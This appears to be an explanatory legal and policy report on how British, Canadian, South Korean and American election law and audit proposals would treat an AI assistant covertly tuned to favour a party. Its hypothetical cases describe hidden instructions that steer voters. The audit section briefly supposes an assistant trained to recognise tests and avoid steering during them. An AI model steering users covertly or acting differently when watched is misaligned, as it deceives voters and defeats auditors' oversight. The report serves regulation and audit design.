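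A second piece of official guidance suggests that even honest voting advice might count as campaigning. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) describes a graphic in which an animal welfare group compares the parties' pledges on fox hunting, marks them out of ten and says which party has the best policies. The guidance treats the graphic as election material because the group has effectively promoted some parties over others.

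Lantern does something similar when a voter asks which party would build the most housing. But the animal welfare group judged the parties by its own views on hunting, while Lantern's user chose the criterion herself. It is also hard to see an assistant as campaigning for any party when it recommends different parties to different people. That defence weakens as more voters with different priorities receive the same recommendation.

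Unplanned skew is the hardest case for this test, because the result depends on how much the reasonable person knows. Someone who saw only the statistics might conclude that the company was campaigning for Quill's party. Someone who also knew that the skew came from training data, and that nobody at the company had noticed it, probably wouldn't. The second view seems right, because the test in the Act depends on the apparent purpose of spending, and the company spent nothing to produce the skew. Evidence from inside the company would therefore matter in Britain, even though nobody has to prove what its chief executive wanted.

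### Cheap steering and private answers

Britain controls campaign spending, so a campaigner's duties grow with the amount it spends. The code sets these thresholds for a general election:

| Spending on regulated campaigning | What follows |
|---|---|
| More than £700 | The spending rules apply, and people and organisations without a qualifying UK connection may not go above this amount |
| More than £10,000 | The campaigner must notify the Electoral Commission first, and goes on a register |
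| Over £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, or over £20,000 in England | The campaigner must report what it spends and the donations it receives |
| More than £250,000 | An auditor's report must accompany the spending return |

The rules cover the 365 days up to and including polling day, even if the government calls the election with only a few weeks' notice.

The code counts staff time directly attributable to the campaign, and overheads only if the campaign increases them. If an engineer spends ten minutes adding a hidden instruction to promote Quill's party, the cost is far below £700. The company could therefore steer millions of conversations without reaching the first threshold, while a small charity that spent £15,000 on leaflets would have to register.

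If the company instead spent £400,000 retraining Lantern to promote the party, it would pass every threshold in the table. It would also face a limit on "targeted" spending, which is spending that promotes one identified party. It would need the party's written authorisation to exceed that limit, and the excess would count towards the party's own spending. The targeted limit doesn't apply to purely negative campaigns, so the company would have more freedom if it tuned Lantern to disparage Drabek's party, though its overall spending limit would still apply.

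Lantern's maker could also argue that the assistant's answers are private. The rules cover material that a campaigner makes available to the public or a section of it, and the code excludes material that goes only to members or to people who have chosen to receive it. Every Lantern user has signed up and asked a question. But they signed up for a general assistant, not for campaign material from a supporter of Quill's party, and anyone can open an account. The Commission would have a good case that these users are a section of the public, though the code doesn't mention chatbots.

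The UK's exclusion for news media would be little help to a general AI assistant. A schedule to the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* exempts election coverage, other than advertisements, in newspapers, periodicals, BBC broadcasts and licensed programmes. It doesn't mention apps or websites, whereas the press exemption in the United States extends to some internet publications. A newspaper that put a chatbot in its own app could at least argue that the answers were part of the paper, but a general assistant has no such connection to a newspaper.

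### Who must sign a message

The digital imprint rules in the *Elections Act 2022* have applied since November 2023. An imprint is a notice that gives the name and address of whoever is responsible for a message, and of anyone on whose behalf they publish it. The rules cover material available to the public in the UK, wherever its publisher is based.

The rules differ for paid adverts and unpaid material. Anyone who pays a platform, in money or in kind, to publish an advert must include an imprint if the advert's sole or main purpose can reasonably be regarded as influencing support for a party, candidate or elected politician. If a supporter of Quill's party bought a recommendation in Lantern's answers, those answers would probably need an imprint.

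Unpaid election material needs an imprint only if it is published by or on behalf of someone on a short list that includes parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaigners. Lantern's maker isn't on the list unless it registers. It could therefore publish "Vote for Quill's party" in its own app without an imprint, as long as it was acting for itself and kept its campaign spending below £10,000. If Quill's party had asked for the answers, the company would probably be publishing on the party's behalf, and the answers would need an imprint even if the party paid nothing.

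An assistant could easily comply with the imprint duty where it applies. The Electoral Commission requires the imprint to appear in the message itself unless the platform's technical limits make that impracticable, and a chatbot can add a line of text. A voice assistant would have to read the name and address aloud, slowly enough for people to understand them.

### The 2026 Bill

The Representation of the People Bill, which the House of Lords was still debating at the start of December 2026, would close part of this gap. It would extend the imprint rules for unpaid material to unregistered campaigners other than individuals, according to the UK Government's *Imprints* (2026). A company that tuned its assistant to promote a party might then have to label the answers, even if the tuning cost only £5. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* reports that Scotland's rules already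 cover unpaid material from unregistered campaign groups.

This would matter more for steering than any change to the spending thresholds, because a label would show voters directly that the answer was campaign material. A company that had hidden its instruction would probably not add the label, but leaving it out would be an offence. The Bill would also make the Electoral Commission the main enforcer of all the imprint rules, a job it currently shares with the police.

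The government's summary of these measures doesn't mention chatbots, and much of the argument in Parliament has been about deepfakes. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government rejected a ban because there is no "reliable" way to tell whether AI made something. That reason wouldn't justify leaving assistants unregulated, since everyone who uses Lantern knows that a machine wrote the answer, though they can't see whether somebody told it to favour a party.

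Lord Doyle's proposed *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would extend the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio to smart speakers and online video. The Lords have not yet decided on it. The amendment would stop campaigns from buying adverts on devices like Alexa, but Alexa's unpaid answers about Kamala Harris would probably not have counted as "advertisements".

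False answers are largely a separate issue from campaigning. The think tank Demos tested five AI services and found factual errors in 34.1% of their answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. The errors included a wrong date for election day and an invented expenses scandal. An invented scandal could lose a candidate votes, but the spending rules would cover it only if the answer looked like part of an attempt to influence the election. Demos wants the government to close this gap. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complained that amendments to the online safety bill had failed because they were outside the bill's scope.

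### Canada: paying for a place

The Canada Elections Act defines election advertising as an advertising message that promotes or opposes a registered party or candidate and is transmitted to the public "by any means" during an election period. A message can also qualify by taking a position on an issue clearly associated with a party. The definition doesn't mention intention, so as written it could cover Lantern's recommendations even if nobody planned them.

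But the message has to be advertising. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, treats an online message as advertising only if placing it costs money or normally would. A sponsored post qualifies, but an ordinary post on the sender's own account doesn't. Lantern's answers appear in its maker's own app and nobody has paid to put them there, so they probably aren't election advertising, even if the company deliberately tuned them.

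The Act also excludes editorials, columns, commentary, interviews and news, and it doesn't limit this exclusion to newspapers and broadcasters. An AI company could therefore argue, more plausibly than in Britain, that a recommendation is commentary, although the recommendation has no human author. A separate exclusion covers personal political views that individuals post online without payment. The chief executive could use it to endorse Quill's party on a personal account, but the company couldn't use it for Lantern's answers.

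In 2018 Canada's Parliament extended the rules to "partisan activities", such as canvassing and rallies, which promote or oppose a party or candidate by means other than advertising. This category fits deliberate steering better than advertising does. If Lantern's maker paid engineers to make the assistant promote Quill's party, the cost of their work could count as a partisan activity expense, even though nobody paid to place the answers. If the skew were unplanned, there would be no such expense.

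An outside campaigner, which Canadian law calls a third party, must register once it has spent $500 on regulated activities during an election period. A day of an engineer's work might cost more than that, but a hidden instruction that took ten minutes to write would cost less. Registered third parties also face spending limits. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld such limits on independent advertising in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), partly to stop wealthy people from drowning out others. The US Supreme Court has rejected that reason for limiting independent spending, so Canada can cap spending on steering that an American company could fund without limit at home.

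If Quill's party had asked for the tuning, the company would have made a non-monetary contribution, which Canadian corporations may not give. Canada values such gifts at their commercial value, meaning the lowest price the supplier charges for the same kind and amount of service. If the supplier isn't in that business, Canada uses the lowest price another business in the area charges. For the retraining of Lantern, this rule would point to the price of engineering work rather than the work's value in votes. But it wouldn't settle whether the company had supplied engineering or advertising, which was also the main difficulty in valuing the gift under American law.

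### South Korea: no marks and no rankings

Article 108-3 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act lets media outlets and many kinds of groups compare the policies and pledges of parties and candidates and publish the results. They may not order the parties or candidates by score, rank or grade. They also may not set up or run the panel of evaluators in a way that favours anyone, and they must publish their criteria and methods. A group that campaigns for a candidate must disclose whom it supports when it publishes a comparison.

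The animal welfare group's graphic would therefore break the Korean rule because it gives marks out of ten. In Britain, the group would only have to put its name and address on it. An unscored table of what each party promises on fox hunting would be acceptable in both countries.

The rule concerns comparisons of policies and pledges, which an assistant can still explain in detail, and is narrower than Brazil's ban on recommendations by AI systems. If a voter asked Lantern about housing, it could set out how many homes each party promised and how each would pay for them. "Quill's party gets 8 out of 10 and Drabek's gets 5" would be a score. "Vote for Quill's party" is harder to classify, because it contains no score and ranks only one party. But it places that party above all the others, so a regulator could reasonably call it a ranking that gives only first place.

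For two other reasons, the National Election Commission, which administers South Korea's elections, might not be able to use Article 108-3 against a chatbot. Lawmakers wrote the article for media outlets and groups that publish evaluations, and Lantern's maker may be neither. The article also covers published comparisons, while Lantern gives its answer to one person. A narrow reading on either point would exempt chatbots from restrictions that apply to newspapers.

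The company could still face the Act's general rules on campaigning. The Act defines campaigning as activity to get someone elected or to stop them from being elected, and excludes merely expressing an opinion. In 2016, South Korea's Supreme Court held that this purpose must be objectively recognisable from a voter's point of view, which is close to the British test. A hidden instruction to promote Quill's party might qualify once someone discovered it. But the voter sees only what looks like neutral advice. It's unclear whether a court would treat the voter as knowing about an instruction the company had kept secret.

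South Korea's best-known rule on AI in elections covers deepfakes. Since January 2024, the Act has banned campaigning with realistic AI-made audio, images and video during the 90 days before an election. The ban doesn't apply to Lantern's written recommendation, however strongly it favours one party.

### The same recommendation in three countries

The table uses the earlier example in which Lantern recommends Quill's party to 70% of undecided users. In this version, the company does business in each country and has had no contact with the party.

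| Country | If nobody planned the skew | If the company ordered it | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Probably outside the spending rules | Regulated if it costs more than £700 and users count as a section of the public | Stronger signs of an electoral purpose, or higher spending |
| Canada | Probably neither advertising nor a partisan activity | Probably not advertising, but possibly a partisan activity, with registration at $500 | Payment to place the recommendation, which would make it advertising |
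| South Korea | A scored or ranked comparison could be illegal, if Article 108-3 covers the company | The same, and the tuning might also count as campaigning | Removing the scores, ranking and recommendation |

If a supporter of the party paid Lantern's maker to show the recommendation to more users, its legal treatment would change most in Canada. The message would have a placement cost, so it would probably count as election advertising and need to identify who authorised it. In Britain it would probably need an imprint. In South Korea, the payment wouldn't affect whether a scored comparison counts as a ranking.

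Suppose the company removed the recommendation and scores but told Lantern to describe Quill's pledges warmly and Drabek's coldly. The answer would be more likely to comply with South Korea's ban on ranking, although it might still steer voters. A British regulator could still consider its tone, and in Canada the answer could still count as promoting a party. A rule about form is easier to check than one about purpose, because a screenshot can show a score, but it is also easier for a company to follow while still favouring the same party.

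## What disclosure and audit rules are proposed, and could they detect steering?

Most disclosure rules, whether in force or proposed, would reveal steering only when somebody pays for it. An audit can find unequal answers whatever the cause, but it can't establish the cause. An investigator needs the company's internal records to do that, and few proposals would make a company keep them and hand them over.

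Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, finds that the United States has no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, which leaves campaigns and AI developers to cope with "outdated rules written for other problems".

### Labels and registers

A label shows voters who is behind a message as they read it. The EU already requires labels on paid political messages, and Britain may soon extend its imprint rules to unregistered organisations. California's AB 2355 requires campaigns to label adverts they made or altered with AI. If Quill were running for governor there, her campaign would have to label a video it made with Lantern, but Lantern's maker would not have to label an answer in which Lantern recommended her.

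California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces that law. In an August interview, Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026), its chair, Adam Silver, said he sees nothing inherently bad about AI but thinks the public should know when a campaign uses it to deceive. He also worries that the AI label "is becoming an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter, because research by the American Association of Political Consultants found that such a label changes how at least some voters interpret an advert.

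That effect is a drawback for an honest advert, but it would be the purpose of a label on a recommendation that Quill's campaign had bought, because a voter who knew about the payment would have good reason to trust the answer less. A label that only identified the answer as AI-written would give Lantern's users no new information.

Silver also thinks fines after an election matter less than voters knowing who is behind a message before they vote, according to Daily Journal's *Adam Silver on policing money and ethics in California politics* (2026). But the FPPC has only about 40 enforcement staff and relies heavily on complaints. Anyone who sees a billboard without the required notice can send in a photo. A voter could also send in a screenshot of Lantern's answer, but nothing in it would show that somebody had paid for it, so she wouldn't know a label was missing.

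A public register deals with part of that problem. Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to keep a copy of each advert and record its cost, the audience it targeted and reached, and how often people saw it. They must also record any AI they supplied to make "synthetic media" for it. They must keep these records for five years and show them to anyone who asks. Campaign Legal Center's *Meta Violated Washington State Disclosure Requirements, State Court Rules* calls the law a critical transparency measure. If Quill's campaign for state office bought a place in Lantern's answers, the deal should appear in the register, but a hidden instruction that nobody had paid for would not.

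### Instructions, logs and outside access

President Trump's 2025 order on buying "unbiased" AI is the closest thing the United States has to a rule on hidden instructions. It lets companies that sell to the government meet part of its neutrality requirement by disclosing an assistant's instructions, specifications or test results. Anthropic and xAI voluntarily publish instructions for their public chatbots. xAI began doing so after Grok's unprompted comments about South Africa.

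A duty to publish Lantern's instructions would force the chief executive in Case 3, who secretly tunes Lantern against Drabek, to either reveal the line about Drabek's lawsuits or publish a false version. He is unlikely to reveal the line, but a false version would be a specific claim that a consumer-protection regulator could check. If he had engineers retrain Lantern instead, there would be no instruction to publish.

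Both methods would benefit from a dated log of who changed the assistant's instructions or training, and on whose orders. The log wouldn't need to include voters' conversations, so it would raise fewer privacy problems than storing millions of chats. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically from December 2027, and their providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. It is unclear whether those logs must include every change to an assistant's instructions. Six months is also short for an election case, since the FEC has about five years to seek a civil penalty.

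The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest services to undergo outside audits and give researchers access to data. In the United States, Senator Chris Coons's Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given approved researchers data from large social media companies, but the 2023 bill wasn't written for AI assistants and expired when that Congress ended.

Legislators have mostly asked for records of payments, while scholars have focused on testing the answers AI systems give. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, argue that no standard audit exists for AI systems that handle election information, and propose one as a first step.

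| What the company would have to do | Regulators and legislators | Scholars and advocacy groups | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label political messages | EU: in force for paid messages. UK: bill before the Lords. California: in force for campaigns' AI-made adverts | FDD wants labels on answers that rely on hostile states' media | Case 5, and Case 4 in some countries, if the company complies |
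| Publish instructions and policies | US: one way for government vendors to comply | Boselli and colleagues want Brazilian compliance plans made public | Cases 3 and 4, if the company wrote an instruction and publishes it honestly |
| Keep a register of paid placement | EU and Washington State: in force. Maryland: blocked for the newspapers that sued. Honest Ads Act: lapsed | Campaign Legal Center supports Washington's law | Case 5, if the campaign pays the assistant's maker |
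| Keep logs | EU: from December 2027 for high-risk systems | ITS Rio archives assistants' answers itself | Cases 3 and 4, if an investigator can demand the logs |
| Submit to outside audits | EU: in force for designated services | Peters and colleagues offer a standard test; Nascimento wants public tests in Brazil | Unequal answers in any case, but not the reason for them |
| Give researchers data | EU: in force for designated services. US: bill lapsed | AlgorithmWatch uses the EU right to study Google's AI summaries | Case 1, and sudden changes that suggest a decision |

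None of these proposals would do much about the consultant in Case 5 who fills the web with pages about Quill. Lantern's maker has no payment to register and no instruction to publish. The campaign's spending reports would show what it paid the consultant, and an audit might show that Lantern relied on the pages, but somebody would have to connect the payment to the pages.

### The companies' own tests

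OpenAI promises politically neutral answers, and before the 2024 election it told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. Anthropic's, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for an essay defending the Republican one. A Claude model did the main grading, judging whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Anthropic's Claude models scored 94% and 95%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's use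 of its own model as the main grader is a reason for caution, though its models didn't rank first and it released the test so that others could repeat it.

This is a good way to look for a general tilt between parties, but it would probably miss an instruction about Drabek, because Lantern would have no reason to mention him in essays on healthcare policy.

OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in several ways, from left-wing and emotional to right-wing and emotional. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If half a percent of its answers concerned politics, roughly the share Anthropic found in Claude's American conversations, as many as 2% of the political answers could be biased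 without contradicting OpenAI's estimate.

### How an outside audit works

Suppose a university wants to know whether Lantern treats Quill and Drabek alike. It needs questions that voters actually ask, which it could collect from surveys or volunteers' chat histories. Lantern's maker has a far better sample but may not share it. The university should also include unusual questions. Amazon had blocked the questions it expected about Trump and Biden, but Alexa went wrong on a question that hardly anybody had asked.

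The researchers then write paired prompts, such as "Why should I vote for Quill?" and "Why should I vote for Drabek?" Some real questions can't be paired fairly. For example, "What were Drabek's lawsuits about?" makes little sense for Quill if nobody has sued her. But dropping all such questions would remove the subject the hidden instruction applies to.

An assistant's answer to the same question can vary, so the researchers ask each question repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time. They also vary the user, because a company could steer only people who seem undecided, although Lantern might also answer a retired landlord and a young tenant differently for innocent reasons. The researchers should test the public app as well as the interface that programmers use, because the hidden instructions may exist only in the app.

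Next, graders mark each answer as supportive, critical, neutral or a refusal. Where possible, they should work from copies with the candidates' names removed, so that their own preferences affect the grades less. At least two people should grade a sample independently, because the results are unreliable if graders often disagree about what counts as "supportive".

Finally, the university has to repeat the test after each update. Within two months, Meta AI went from refusing to rank Brazilian candidates to ranking them in every answer. A company might also try to make its assistant recognise the test and avoid steering during it, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during tests. Using ordinary-looking accounts and questions, spread over several weeks, would make the test harder to recognise.

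### Polistemics

Peters and colleagues tested models on the narrower skill of accurately explaining a party's position from a text. They took the positions from two established voting guides for the 2025 national elections, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on seven German and eight Dutch parties.

In the basic version, a model received a passage with the party's reasons for its position and had to explain where the party stood. In five variations, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, added a conflicting passage from another party, placed it among irrelevant passages, or replaced it with an opposing party's position. Assistants face some of the same problems when a little-known candidate has published almost nothing, or when old and new statements conflict.

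The researchers measured three things:

- Faithfulness: whether the answer conveys the position in the passage without inventing or omitting anything important.
- Impartiality: whether the answer avoids praising or condemning the party, adding loaded language, softening the party's own rhetoric or presenting its views as facts.
- Calibration: whether the answer is as confident as the evidence allows, and admits when the evidence is missing or unclear.

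Three smaller AI models judged each answer through yes-or-no questions, and the majority decided. The researchers averaged the three measures within each condition, then combined the conditions with a geometric mean, which a single bad result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A model that scored 99% in one condition and 50% in another would get about 70%, instead of 74.5%.

These are the German results:

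| Model | Overall score | Average gap between the best- and worst-served party |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 86.6% | 11.9 points |

With a clear passage, the models averaged 97% and treated the parties much alike. The average fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it contradicted another, and the gaps between parties grew. When the evidence was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that it was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Those answers were mostly right, but Qwen's score for the left-wing Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties, a difference that an overall score can hide.

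Impartiality averaged 98%. The one weak point was that the models, especially GPT-5.4 in German, toned down the parties' language, most of all the far-right AfD's. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's result improved most. This is the study's most useful finding for someone auditing steering, because only the names changed, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to the name.

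However, Peters and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with fixed wording and no user profiles. They didn't check the AI judges against human ones, and when they repeated the judging, the verdicts on softened language differed 18.2% of the time. They also accessed the models through a programming interface and supplied the evidence themselves. Lantern could do very well on this test and still bring up Drabek's lawsuits whenever a voter used the app.

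### A 14-point gap

Suppose the university asks Lantern 400 questions about each candidate. Graders mark 248 answers about Quill as supportive (62%) and 192 about Drabek (48%), a gap of 14 percentage points.

Some of that could be luck. The usual estimate of the uncertainty, the standard error, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 21 points. Zero is well outside that interval, which makes chance a poor explanation.

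This calculation assumes 400 separate questions. If the university had asked only 40 questions ten times each, and Lantern gave the same kind of answer every time, it would effectively have only 40 observations per candidate. The interval would then run from about −8 to 36 points, and the result would prove very little. Repeated runs measure how consistent an assistant is, but they don't replace a wide range of questions. Detecting a small skew also takes many more questions. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the university would need about 4,700 separate questions per candidate.

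If the audit was sound, Lantern treats the candidates unequally on these questions. But its training data could have caused the gap, and so could the chief executive's instruction or the consultant's web pages. Further tests can narrow down the cause:

| Result of a further test | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears when Lantern can't search the web | Lantern is repeating what it finds online |
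| The gap appears in the app but not in the programming interface | The app's hidden instructions, or its other settings, are responsible |
| The gap begins on the day of an update and affects only this race | Somebody may have made a decision about the candidates |
| The gap remains in every version and resembles gaps in other races | The training data or the raters' tastes are a likelier cause |

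Even the third result wouldn't prove a political purpose. An engineer might have added an instruction because Lantern had been falsely accusing Drabek of crimes, and the correction might have had an unintended effect. The FEC dismissed the Gmail complaint, which relied on a much larger gap, because the experiment showed only a correlation. A regulator that doesn't need to prove purpose, such as Brazil's electoral court, could make more use of the university's figures.

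Once the university published the audit, Lantern's maker could no longer say it didn't know about the skew. The audit contained no evidence of purpose, but the company's emails about how to respond could provide it.

### What would neutral answers look like?

Lantern's maker could accept that the 14-point gap exists but deny that it is a bias. Suppose Drabek has settled two fraud suits and Quill has never been sued. Giving both candidates supportive answers 55% of the time might then be what journalists call false balance, because it could hide a difference that voters would want to know about.

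Drabek would reply that the bias lies in the choice of facts. Lantern may describe his lawsuits accurately while leaving out that Quill has missed a third of her votes as a state legislator. To decide whether that is fair, an auditor has to judge how much a settled lawsuit matters compared with a missed vote, and voters disagree on that.

The published tests already use conflicting ideas of neutrality. Anthropic has told Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. In *Polistemics*, Peters and colleagues fail a model for softening a party's rhetoric, because voters then see the party as milder than it presents itself. A model that described the AfD's immigration policy in calm, official language could satisfy Anthropic's guidance and fail the *Polistemics* question.

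Some kinds of unequal treatment are much easier to agree on. An assistant that gives reasons to vote for Quill should also give reasons to vote for Drabek, or refuse both requests. An auditor can also rule out the candidates' differing records as an explanation by giving Lantern the same invented biography twice, once under each candidate's name, and asking for a summary. If Lantern adds lawsuits only to Drabek's version, the biography can't explain the difference. The lawsuits might come from the model's training, so this wouldn't prove that anyone instructed Lantern to add them, but the company could no longer defend the summary as a faithful account of the text.

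Equal procedures are therefore a better legal standard than equal praise. A regulator could ask whether the company applies the same instructions, sources and corrections to both candidates, without having to decide which candidate deserves more praise.

### Would American courts allow these rules?

Maryland passed its register law in 2018, after Russian operatives tried to influence the 2016 presidential election online. It required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who bought each political advert and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued. In *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the law's enforcement against them.

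Judge Wilkinson reasoned that a campaign will put up with disclosure because it wants to win, while a website that runs adverts to make money can stop taking political ones. Google had already done so in Maryland. The law also didn't cover unpaid posts, which the Russian effort had mainly relied on, and the state couldn't identify any foreign-funded political advert on a news site. The court left open what would happen if a social media company sued.

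Washington State's case against Meta dealt with that situation. Three people had made 12 requests for information about political adverts, and Meta didn't dispute that its responses broke the law. A trial judge counted 822 violations, fined Meta the maximum of $10,000 for each and tripled the total to $24.66 million because Meta had acted intentionally. Legal costs added about $10.5 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest ever for campaign finance violations in the United States.

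In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), six of the Washington Supreme Court's nine justices upheld Meta's liability on 18 June but split evenly over the reasons. Three applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure law to be closely related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it. Three applied a more lenient test because they considered Meta's dealings with advertisers commercial speech. The remaining three justices wanted a trial court to examine the facts behind Meta's free speech claim. Six justices accepted the trial judge's way of counting the violations, but no majority voted to affirm or reverse the penalty, so it stood.

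The Campaign Legal Center, which had supported the state, says the court held that weak disclosure will increase polarisation and misinformation, and that AI heightens these risks. But the lead opinion, which only three justices signed, mentions these as potential risks that outside groups had raised in a brief.

The lead opinion in Washington distinguished the Maryland case because that ruling concerned news outlets. But the two courts also disagree about why companies stop carrying political adverts. Wilkinson treated this as an effect of the law, while the lead opinion called it Meta's own choice. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 13 November, asks the US Supreme Court to resolve the conflict. In the meantime, a state judge has paused the order requiring Meta to comply fully, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

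A register of paid placements in Lantern's answers would have a good chance of being upheld under the Washington ruling. The lead opinion emphasised that only Meta had all the relevant information about its adverts. Similarly, only Lantern's maker would know the full details of a paid recommendation. If the register led AI companies to stop selling such recommendations, voters would lose little.

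Rules on unpaid answers are riskier. If Lantern's maker had to label, log and report every answer about a candidate, it might have Lantern refuse all political questions, and voters would lose the useful answers along with the slanted ones. The justices who relied on commercial speech were considering the sale of adverts, so their reasoning doesn't easily extend to unpaid answers. A state would also need better evidence of harm than Maryland had, and there is little evidence so far that assistants' ordinary answers change votes.

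A requirement to publish political policies could face its own legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Lantern's maker could raise the same objection if a state ordered it to explain publicly what it considers a fair answer about a candidate.

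The narrowest rule would require large AI companies to keep a dated copy of any instruction that names a candidate and show it to a regulator after a credible complaint. This would cost little, since the companies have already written the text. In the Meta case, the state's expert estimated that compliance would cost about $200,000, and the lead opinion rejected Meta's claim that the burden was heavy because Meta had given no specific figures. But the Fourth Circuit objected to private inspection by the state as well as to publication, because it saw no clear limit on what officials might demand from a newsroom next. Even this rule could fail if courts treated Lantern's maker as part of the press.
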